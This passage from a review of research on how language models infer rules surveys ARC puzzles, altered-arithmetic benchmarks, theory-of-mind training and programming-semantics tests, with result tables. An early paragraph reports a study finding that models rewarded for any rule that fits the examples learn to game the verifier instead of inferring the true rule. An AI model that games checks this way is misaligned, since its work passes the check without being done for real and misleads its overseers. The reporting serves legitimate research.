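The test rules were new, but they came from the same family as the training rules and used the same colours, lengths and loads. On the basic tier, eastbound and westbound trains also differ only in the facts that matter to the rule, so comparing one of each reveals much of the rule. The checker accepts any rule that labels every train in the problem correctly, even if it differs from the program's own rule. On the hard tier, OpenAI's o3 solved 45% of the problems without this training, nine times as many as the fine-tuned model.

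Fine-tuning on trains also raised Llama's scores on ordinary exam questions. It gained 17 points on high-school statistics and 14 on computer science, but only 2.8 on the whole MMLU exam, which includes both subjects. Few of these questions require inferring a rule, so the fine-tuning improved something broader than rule inference.

A model can be rewarded for rules that label the given examples correctly, instead of being trained on the true rules. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that this reward can train a model away from inferring the rule, and that a stricter check removes the effect.

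### When the examples leave the answer uncertain

A true rule makes a clean training target, but evidence in everyday life is often too thin to settle on one answer. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained on such cases. A language model writes a short scenario, for example about a sports player who wins steadily but loses one match, and a question about how strong the player is. It then turns the scenario into a probabilistic program, which specifies how strength and luck produce results. Running the program gives a probability for each answer from 0 to 100, and the fine-tuned model learns to match all of them:

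loss = −Σₖ pₖ log p̂ₖ,

where pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and p̂ₖ is the model's.

Here the models infer a hidden quantity, such as a player's strength, rather than a rule that fixes every output. The tests included patterns of wins and losses absent from training, not just new questions about familiar scenarios, and the fine-tuned models came much closer to the programs' answers on these patterns. Models trained only on sports also improved on healthcare scenarios. On held-out sports scenarios, the share of variation in human judgments that the model explained rose from 51% to 78%, about the same share as an earlier set of probabilistic programs explained.

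Some of this improvement may come from learning the programs' assumptions, such as how often a stronger player loses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, was further from the programs' answers than the untrained Llama-3-8B, which would be surprising if the test measured only skill at induction. The human comparison is better evidence because people had not seen the programs.

Gains on outside benchmarks depended on what the model was trained to predict. Training on the full probabilities cut Llama's average error on a set of real-world estimates from 29.0 to 23.3 and raised its accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests by one to four points. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scenarios but trained only on the average answer, accuracy fell slightly on most of those tests.

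### Stating the rule before the answer

Another approach changes what the model has to write. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses stories about what people know. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy. The question is what Noor will do. The rule is short and links belief to action: if Noor thinks the pitcher still holds oat milk, she will make the latte with it.

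The researchers trained open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on the same stories, to answer either with or without stating a rule. For supervised fine-tuning, GPT-5-mini wrote the example rules. In reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. The correct format, which included a rule containing the word "if", earned half a point. The table gives average accuracy.

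| Training | Without a rule | With a rule first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 52.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.0% (free reasoning) | 74.2% |

Supervised training on rules may have done worse because it mostly trains the model to reproduce GPT-5-mini's wording. A rule has many more tokens than an answer, so it contributes most of the loss. Reinforcement learning rewards the answer directly, regardless of how the rule is worded.

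Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the advantage of rules in reinforcement learning. On the hardest set of stories, Qwen2.5-7B got 44.4% right with free reasoning, 46.1% when made to reason briefly, and 60.0% with a rule. But the reward didn't depend on whether the rule was true. When Oh and colleagues gave the trained models' rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from models with at least 3 billion weights generally helped it, while rules from smaller models made it worse. The smaller models' rules can't have been a sound account of the stories, even though most of those models had become more accurate themselves.

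All the test stories came from the same four collections as the training stories. The gains from the earlier theory-of-mind training did not carry over to other kinds of question, and these results don't show that stating a rule would change that.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, and each pair shows a grid before and after the same transformation. The solver must then produce the transformed version of a new grid, correct in every cell. The rule might be "remove the top and bottom objects" or "continue the line until it hits a wall". Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, one digit for each colour.

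Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, used ARC to compare two ways of training. In induction, the model writes a Python program that turns each example input grid into its output, and that program is then run on the new grid. In transduction, the model predicts the new output grid directly. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B for each method on the same problems. Larger models generated up to 400,000 of these problems by varying and recombining 100 to 160 human-written programs.

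Inductive models, which write programs, and models that predict the output directly solved mostly different puzzles, and this difference persisted across training runs with different random seeds. Programs did better on exact calculation and on rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction did better on rules that depend on a loose visual impression. Programs can also be checked against the examples, and any that fail must be wrong. The best system therefore generated up to 20,000 programs per puzzle and used direct prediction when none of them fitted the examples. It solved 54.4% of 400 validation puzzles, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 98% for the best people.

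About 9% of the programs that reproduced the examples still gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Roughly half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the other programs that fit the examples were right, so a majority vote would have corrected them.

Better training data helped induction more than transduction. When GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o-mini generated the training puzzles, the induction score rose from 11.1% to 18.8% and the transduction score from 13.5% to 15.3%. Richer training rules seem to help more when the model has to write the rule down.

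### Keeping the rule separate from the working

*Think Through a Bottleneck* proposes Hourglass reasoning, a method that changes how information moves between calls to the model without changing its weights. The first call reads the examples and writes a scheme for describing the inputs, along with rough notes. The second uses both to write the rule, and the program then discards the notes. A third call turns the rule into code. If the code fails on the examples, another call revises the rule and rewrites the code from scratch. Each call starts with an empty conversation, and those made after the notes are discarded receive only the examples, the scheme, the rule and, for revisions, the current code and its output.

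The comparison method, Self-Refine, lets the model edit its previous answer directly. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved on the first attempt. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the original ARC.

| Method | ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-2, Gemini | Linguistics, GPT-5.5 | Linguistics, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | not tested | not tested | 58.3 | 64.6 |
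| Self-Refine | 51.9 | 54.4 | 25.0 | 32.6 |
| Hourglass | 60.6 | 62.4 | 46.5 | 63.1 |

On linguistics puzzles, both methods that write a rule did worse than a direct answer. The paper's explanation is again that putting a rule into words loses detail. For example, the written rule might leave out a vowel that changes before one particular ending, which a model answering straight from the examples could still copy. Code can't prevent this loss here, because a separate call to the model applies the rule from its wording. Hourglass recovered most of the loss, and when Gemini had five attempts, it solved 79.9% of the puzzles with Hourglass, compared with 68.1% for direct answers.

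The researchers removed or changed parts of the method to find out which mattered on ARC-AGI-2. Hiding the rule from the revising call lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 2.5 points. Asking for the same scheme and rule within one continuous conversation lowered the score to 41.5%, well below Self-Refine, which has no written rule. The largest drop, to 40.1%, came when a weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did everything except the revising. GPT-5.5 could not repair a poor first guess at the rule, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 tended to patch failed rules with exceptions.

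These comparisons have two weaknesses. *Think Through a Bottleneck* reports that Hourglass used about three times as many tokens as Self-Refine with GPT-5.5 and twice as many with Gemini, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. With only 120 ARC puzzles, a score near 60% also has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Gemini scored 11 points higher on its first attempt when the researchers dropped the required format for the rule, but only 2 points higher over five attempts.

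### From 3% to 95.8%

The largest recorded gains in rule inference came from new models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public with no training in the organisers' tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) gives o3's score as 3%. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, while the best entry in its open competition scored 24%. In November 2026 ARC Prize put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

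Each puzzle has a different rule, so this is a very large improvement on held-out rules. Its cause is unclear, because developers changed model size, training and the amount of reasoning at the same time, and hundreds of public puzzles in the same style have been available for practice for years.

A correct grid can also come from a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give both a rule and a grid for 480 simple puzzles from the ConceptARC set. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but failed on the test grid because the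 colour numbers were arbitrary.

When given the grids as text, o3 got about 76% of the outputs right, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The 7% is probably too low, because the researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct grids. People also saw the grids as pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts on rows of digits.

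The researchers don't count an unintended rule that fits the examples as a mistake, and the argument about grue emeralds supports that choice. An unintended rule matters when it gives a different output from the intended one on the next input, as Gemini's did. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models have adapted too closely to the usual digit encoding of the original ARC and ARC-AGI-2, which would inflate scores on both.

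When given pictures instead of text, the models inferred rules better than they applied them. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and produced the right grid for 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Scoring only the grids would therefore underestimate how many rules the models had found.

### Kinds of rule outside the training set

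Training on many rules may teach a model to choose among rules like those it has practised but not help it with other kinds. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, found that fine-tuning on altered forms of arithmetic generalised poorly.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) tested this on a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained in 2023. They used a form of meta-learning, as in the syllogism experiments, and trained the model on thousands of miniature languages. For example, if "fep" means a red disc and "fep blicket" means three red discs, the model should infer that "blicket" means "repeat three times" and apply it to a new word. The challenge in the title dates from 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that neural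 networks do not explain why.

Every rule in Lake and Baroni's training set produced between two and eight discs. Within that range, the model could infer how many times a new word repeats a disc, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving the disc as it is. It also could not copy the output from an example when the rule behind it fell outside the range. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new version without any rule of length four, and it failed at that length even though its training included lengths three and five.

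The model's accuracy also varied within its training range. On 100 new test strings under rules from Lake and Baroni's test, it was always right on 51 and always wrong on 25. On one string, its accuracy was 56% when the new colour was blue and 16% when it was yellow. If it had learned the rule, the colour would have made no difference.

Pretraining exposes a large language model to far more kinds of rule, including repeating things nine times, so it may not fail in the same way. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not give their harder tests to people, though they think people would probably fill in the missing four. The result still suggests that the limits of a training set can restrict what a model is able to infer.

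Larger models can be tested on interactive games. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of ARC, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup that preserved its reasoning between calls. The model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them.

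The same model, GPT-6 Astra, did much worse on the games that Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built for *Witness*. The player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths count. GPT-6 Astra solved 23% of the levels, and the best of the 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 24%. These low scores have several causes besides failing to find the rule. The models could keep notes but could not run code, a run ended at the first unsolved level, and the later levels mainly test planning on larger grids.

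Ning and colleagues trained models on 22 games by reinforcement learning, rewarding only the outcome. The validation games used either new combinations of familiar rules or rules built from unfamiliar parts. A solved level scores the square of the ratio between the actions people needed and the actions the model took, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the points. On 17 private games with new rules, training raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100 with its written reasoning switched off. Without this training, it scored 6.4 on the same games when it could reason at length. The trained model also improved on both kinds of validation game and gained 4.1 points on average on four outside tests of discovery. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not improve.

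The researchers also gave models the rules. On the validation games, this raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, close to the maximum, so its main difficulty there was inferring the rules. Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0 to 10.1. If having the true rules adds only about two points for this model, better inference can hardly explain a gain of more than three from training, although the two experiments used different games and settings. Ning and colleagues' training probably taught it mostly to draw valid paths and waste fewer moves.

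## Is rule inference the limit, rather than unfamiliar inputs?

The argument that language models are limited mainly by inferring rules, and much less by unfamiliar inputs, has three premises. The first is that models given a rule apply it well to inputs they have not seen. The second is that models that have acquired a rule lose little accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. The third is that accuracy drops sharply when researchers hide the rule but keep the problems the same. If all three are true, most wrong answers come from failing to infer the rule.

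If hiding the rule lowers a model's accuracy by more than 25 points, perfect inference would help more than perfect application, provided the model applies the right rule equally accurately whether it was given the rule or inferred it. Hiding the rule lowers accuracy from a to ra + (1 − r)w, where a is accuracy with the right rule, w is accuracy with a wrong one, and r is how often the model infers the right rule. The drop, d = (1 − r)(a − w), is the gain that perfect inference would bring. Perfect application would bring a gain of r(1 − a). Since w can't be negative, r is at most 1 − d/a, so the gain from perfect application is at most (1 − d/a)(1 − a). That is never more than (1 − √d)², which is smaller than d whenever d is above 0.25.

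### The same sums with and without the rule

The most direct test is the *MatheMagic* benchmark, for which O'Brien and colleagues took sums from the worked solutions to school maths problems and altered the arithmetic in nine ways. The table shows what each alteration does to 123+10, which is ordinarily 133.

| Alteration | 123+10 |
|---|---|
| Operators swap meanings, here + and × | 1230 |
| Two digits swap, here 1 and 2, in the question and the result | 133 |
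| Digits run backwards in the question and the result | 223 |
| Digits rotate by one place in the question and the result | 331 |
| The result goes up by a constant, here 5 | 138 |
| The result changes sign | −133 |
| Only the remainder counts, here after dividing by 11 | 1 |
| A trigonometric value replaces the first number, here cos 60° | 10.5 |
| The result appears in another base, here 8 | 205 |

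Swapping 1 and 2 leaves this answer unchanged. The same is true of about one question in five across the benchmark, so a model that ignores the alteration still scores about 20%.

Each model answered five sets of 405 questions. In one setting, the prompt described the alteration. In the other, the prompt contained up to 512 solved examples and no description, though it stated that mathematical notation had changed.

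| Model | Rule stated, no examples | Rule hidden, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B's drop of 30.4 points passes the 25-point test, so inference was its bottleneck. GPT-4o-mini's drop of 24.1 points just misses the threshold, but inference was its bottleneck too. It could have had the right rule at most 66% of the time (47.3/71.4), so applying the rule perfectly would have added at most 0.66 × 28.6, or 19 points, which is less than the 24.1-point drop.

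GPT-5 did better with the examples than with the rule, which is possible under the formula only if the examples also helped it apply the rule. They may well have, since the descriptions were short. The one for a change of base, "The numeral system changed to base 8.", doesn't specify whether the numbers in the question are already in base 8 (they aren't), but a few examples make this clear. Hiding the rule therefore didn't lower GPT-5's score once it had enough examples, and with eight it scored 73.7%.

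The averages hide large differences between alterations. O'Brien and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B 512 examples with and without a description of the rule. Adding the description raised its accuracy from 30.7% to 99.6% on trigonometric values and from 24.9% to 85.3% on reversed digits, so it could apply these rules but not infer them from the examples. On changes of base, accuracy rose only from 36.0% to 43.6%. Models do poorly on sums in unfamiliar bases even when told the base, and the instructions may have lowered accuracy further because every prompt asked for answers in "decimal numbers only". On rotated digits, the description lowered accuracy. About 65% of those questions have the same answer as in ordinary arithmetic, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that telling a model about a new rule biases it towards answers that differ from the ordinary ones.

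A model might also be marked wrong for inferring a different rule that fits the examples just as well. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash turn the model's explanation of each wrong answer into a Python function, and credited the answer if the function reproduced both it and every example in the prompt. This raised GPT-5's accuracy by 59 points with a single example, but added almost nothing for any model from 16 examples onwards. A manual audit found 96 of 100 translations faithful, so the wrong answers with 512 examples probably did not come from other rules that fit the examples.

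Two further tests narrow down what the weaker models found difficult. In the first, the researchers replaced the operators with capital letters, so that 5+4 became 5 A 4. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5-72B scored 99.6%, 55 points more than when familiar operators swapped meanings. It could infer an operator's meaning from examples, but had trouble overriding a meaning it already knew. In the second, each example in a prompt followed a different alteration, so no rule explained them all. With 64 such examples, Qwen2.5-14B used ordinary arithmetic 44.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% when the examples shared a rule. Consistent examples therefore make a model less likely to use ordinary arithmetic, but it often adopts the wrong alternative.

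If models are limited by their ability to infer rules, practice at inferring them should help. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 sets of eight examples for each alteration, leaving out one alteration at a time and testing the model on it. Compared with the standard chat version of the model, accuracy rose by 31.3 points for changed signs and 0.4 for remainders, but fell by 25.5 for swapped digits. Training on a single alteration made the model worse at all the others. Even on new questions with alterations it had trained on, most gains were small, and accuracy on swapped digits fell by 21.4 points.

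These results show that the skill is hard to teach this way, which is compatible with it being the bottleneck. The difficulty may come partly from the training data, which was all generated from one random seed. The seed also sets details such as the constant to add, so the model may have seen so few versions of each alteration that it could memorise them without inferring anything.

### Hidden rules in pictures and in languages

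Experiments with pictures support the same conclusion. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) built problems with six panels that follow a rule, such as having more outlined shapes than filled ones, and six that break it. They trained small open models to state the rule and, separately, to write a program that draws new scenes under a stated rule. They then compared programs written from the true rule with programs written from the rule the model stated. The table gives the percentage of correct scenes.

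| Rule used to write the program | Familiar rules | New combinations of familiar rules |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| The rule the model inferred | 38.7% | 21.2% |

Both drops are larger than 25 points, and Xu and colleagues call recovering the rule a major remaining bottleneck. But the top row complicates the argument that rule inference, rather than unfamiliar inputs, is the limit. Even when given the true rule, the model lost 29 points on new combinations, about as much as when it had to infer the rule.

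GPT-6-Sol, a far larger model that had no training on the task, shows a more extreme gap. On the new combinations, it picked the right rule from a list 84.1% of the time but stated it correctly only 5.3% of the time. Given the true rule, it drew 83.4% of scenes correctly. The 5.3% may be too low, because a small model marked each statement against the intended rule and nobody checked whether the stated rule also separated the twelve panels. The small model agreed with people 94% of the time, but a marker that rejected every statement would agree about as often when nearly all of them are wrong.

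*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, November 2026) introduces a test in which the answer is the rule itself, so mistakes in applying the rule can't affect the result. The model sees sentences in an unnamed language with their English translations and has to answer a question about its grammar, such as whether numbers come before or after nouns. In Hausa they come after, as in *watanni uku* ("months three") for "three months".

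When the languages' names were withheld, the three models could still identify between 59% and 80% of the 195 languages from 16 sentence pairs, and they seem to have answered largely from what they already knew. Shuffling the translations so that none matched its sentence changed the two open models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points when they were given up to 128 pairs.

The researchers then enciphered the sentences by replacing their letters. Translations now helped, but only where the hidden language's grammar matched the grammar of the language used for the translations. Given Japanese translations, Gemma 4 wrongly judged that 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last do so, as Japanese does. Without translations, the figure was 15%. On the 24 languages that no model could recognise, always giving the world's most common answer would score 74.8%, and neither open model beat that.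 Where the most common answer was wrong, scores fell when sentences were added. Gemma 4 scored 41.0% from the language's name alone and 36.7% with 16 sentence pairs.

This looks like very weak inference, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. The benchmark never tests models on applying a stated rule, so it can't show that inference is the harder step. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that some features may be impossible to work out from the sentences they used, in which case a linguist would fail too.

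### Stated rules that models misapply

Models do much worse when they have to combine several stated rules than when they apply one rule once, as in adding a constant to a sum. In *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), each question describes a situation that takes five rules to resolve, and the prompt contains 200 rules, including those five. In a refund policy, for example, customers may return an item within seven days, but not if they have opened it, unless it is defective. Another model marks each answer against a list of requirements and gives points only for those the answer fully meets. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest when all five rules came from the same source, with 53.8 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on rules from mixed sources, with 50.3.

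Rules with exceptions were the hardest. The models applied them correctly 34.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for rules that conflict with another rule. Failing to mention a rule counted as an error, so some of the errors came from not finding the right rules among the 200. Even among answers that cited all five relevant rules, 65.6% misapplied at least one, and 74.9% failed to carry conclusions properly from one step to the next. When the prompt contained only the relevant rules, MiniMax-M2.7's score rose from 25.4 to just 40.5.

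Yu and colleagues switched off the models' written reasoning wherever they could, which probably lowered the scores a good deal. The marking also favours answers that follow the reference chain of reasoning, so a model can lose points for reaching the right conclusion by another route. The effect of chain length is harder to explain in these ways. Scores averaged 68.1 when the longest chain in a question had two steps, 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four.

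Stated rules can also conflict with what a model learned in training. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a program in a small programming language, along with a complete set of formal rules for running it, and asked for the final values of the program's variables. In one version the familiar operators swapped meanings, so + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In another, symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. The table shows accuracy on short programs written by people.

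| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The prompt contains every rule, so the models don't have to infer any. Most of the models could also match formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the notation. Yet the way the rules were written greatly affected some models' accuracy. With swapped meanings, using a second notation that breaks each operation into smaller steps lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 71% to 7% but raised o3-mini's from 41% to 63%.

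CosmicAI, an astronomy-focused AI institute involved in the study, reports in its summary *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning”* (November 2026) that only Gemini 2.5 Pro did reliably well on all three tasks. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) made the task easier by asking only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. Open coding models still did especially poorly when the symbols had swapped meanings or were new, so the length of the required answer does not fully explain the difficulty.

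In most of these results, swapped meanings hurt performance more than new symbols did, just as swapped operators hurt more than letters in altered arithmetic. Models find it hard to override a familiar meaning whether they have to infer the new one or can read it in the prompt. Comparisons that hide the rule of an altered arithmetic therefore measure both how hard the rule is to infer and how strongly the old meaning persists. For the weaker models, the persistence of the old meaning may account for much of the drop. Claude Opus 5's large gain on the hidden-rule games when it received the rules is cleaner evidence about inference, because those rules don't contradict anything so familiar.

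### Unfamiliar inputs under a known rule

Some evidence supports the premise that rules carry over to unfamiliar inputs. GPT-3.5 got nearly all the base-9 sums right in a block removed from its training data, and Cao and colleagues found that practice on symbolic problems sometimes helped with prose ones. But GPT-2 failed in the middle of such a block, and the chain-of-thought models of Yang and colleagues did much worse on texts only modestly longer than those in training.

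In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report the same collapse on addition problems. Models were close to perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on but failed abruptly on longer ones. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse. They expect a model that has the right rule and only makes slips to decline gradually, so they take the abrupt collapse as a sign that the models never had the rule.

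That inference is not quite safe. A transformer needs to represent each digit's position in the text, and one trained on ten-digit sums may not do this reliably for the thirtieth digit. It could then fail abruptly because it gets the digits' positions wrong, even if its procedure for adding is right. Barman and colleagues themselves cite findings that performance on longer sums depends strongly on how models represent position.

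The small programming language is a better test because its rules are in the prompt and, in the ordinary version, familiar from training, so a failure on long programs can't come from not knowing the rules. The table compares short programs written by people (typically 19 lines), programs that a model translated from C++ (typically 106 lines), and large, deeply nested, randomly generated programs (typically 794 lines).

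| Model | Written by people | Translated | Randomly generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 83% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 96% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 69% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested the models without the rules in the prompt. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro then did slightly better on the random programs, at 57% and 73%. They did not need the rules stated, but they still got many programs wrong. Long, tangled programs are surely rare in training data, although nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how rare. It is also unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliarity and how much from length, since a typical random program takes about 190 steps to run and a typical short one about 20. A model that makes a mistake in 0.2% of steps would get 68% of 190-step programs right, close to Gemini's score.

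### A wrong rule, or the right rule misapplied?

Most of the failures on unfamiliar inputs come from models that learned the rule from examples. If such a model learned a shortcut instead, its errors on these inputs may come from applying the wrong rule correctly, which would make them failures of rule inference.

Barman and colleagues develop this objection from an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which resembles the one about grue emeralds. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 can't show from past sums that "plus" didn't mean "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Training data and test questions are finite records of the same kind. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on an out-of-distribution test doesn't prove that a model has the rule, and describe out-of-distribution failures as failures to follow a rule.

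The objection makes the argument for rule inference impossible to refute if it is taken to its extreme. If every failure on unfamiliar inputs shows that the model never acquired the rule, then models that have acquired a rule never fail on unfamiliar inputs, by definition. Inference would be the bottleneck only because every failure had been labelled a failure of inference, and all of them could be labelled failures of application just as easily.

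A model's outputs alone may not show whether it applied the right rule incompletely or fully applied a narrower rule. *BDH-CQ* (2026) makes this point about a model that solves grid puzzles. If the model changes only some of the cells it should have changed, either process could have produced the same grid.

One question is whether the examples determine the rule. If they don't, a wrong answer may show only that the learner and the experimenter have different default assumptions. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. A rule that swaps the two labels whenever that pixel is yellow fits the training pictures perfectly and is nearly as easy for a network to represent as the intended rule, so even a preference for simple rules may not exclude it.

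As Kripke's sceptic points out, no finite set of examples rules out every rival rule, so in practice we can only ask whether the examples rule out every rival in some stated class. The training sums around a removed block are consistent with a rule that has an exception inside the block, so GPT-2's failure there is a poor default assumption rather than a clear error of reasoning or a slip. In Gray's experiment with a missing three-cell pattern, the examples did determine the missing output, so models that didn't find it failed at inference. For altered arithmetic with 16 or more examples, the check with Python functions gives fairly good evidence that few rivals were left, but the picture problems and the language questions have no such check.

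The other observation is whether the model follows its own wrong rule consistently. A model applying a wrong rule makes the same error each time it gets the same problem, and its errors fall where its rule and the right one disagree. Slips are more scattered and often change from one attempt to the next. The models that Yang and colleagues trained with planted shortcuts clearly learned a wrong rule, since most of their test answers followed the misleading signal.

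O'Brien and colleagues examined the models' wrong answers to their altered sums. With 512 examples, a Python function made from the explanation a model gave reproduced that model's wrong answer 99.2% of the time for GPT-5, 91.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The stated rules were almost never right. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that induction is harder than deduction.

They describe the higher percentages in two conflicting ways, once as how often the function reproduces the examples in the prompt and once as how often the model applied its own reasoning correctly. Only the second can be right. If 99.2% of GPT-5's wrong answers had come with rules that fitted all 512 examples, the check for other valid rules would have credited most of them, and it credited almost none. So the figures suggest that the models seldom made mistakes in carrying out what they wrote. But each function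 came from the explanation of a single answer, so agreement with that answer doesn't show that the model would use the same rule on the next question. Some explanations only drew an analogy with a nearby example.

Beger and colleagues describe a related problem on grid puzzles, where a model's rule was sometimes a list of separate cases, one for each example. Such a list fits all the examples but doesn't determine the output for a new grid, so the model has no wrong rule to follow consistently.

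A stronger test uses many new inputs on which two rules disagree. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that learned to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, like (()). A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings such as )(, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested.

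Most models followed one rule or the other quite systematically. Some accepted nearly all of these strings, as a counter would, and others rejected most of them. The rule a model learned depended on its number of layers, a training setting that keeps weights small, and the random seed. The examples were consistent with both rules, so learning to count was not a reasoning error, and the counting models applied their rule well. The researchers could often predict which rule a model would follow from the brackets its attention picked out in familiar strings. But when they disabled parts of the models whose attention pattern predicted the nesting rule, some of those parts turned out to work against it.

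A small third group of models, all with one layer, fits neither description. They accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings that should be rejected. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they trained on.
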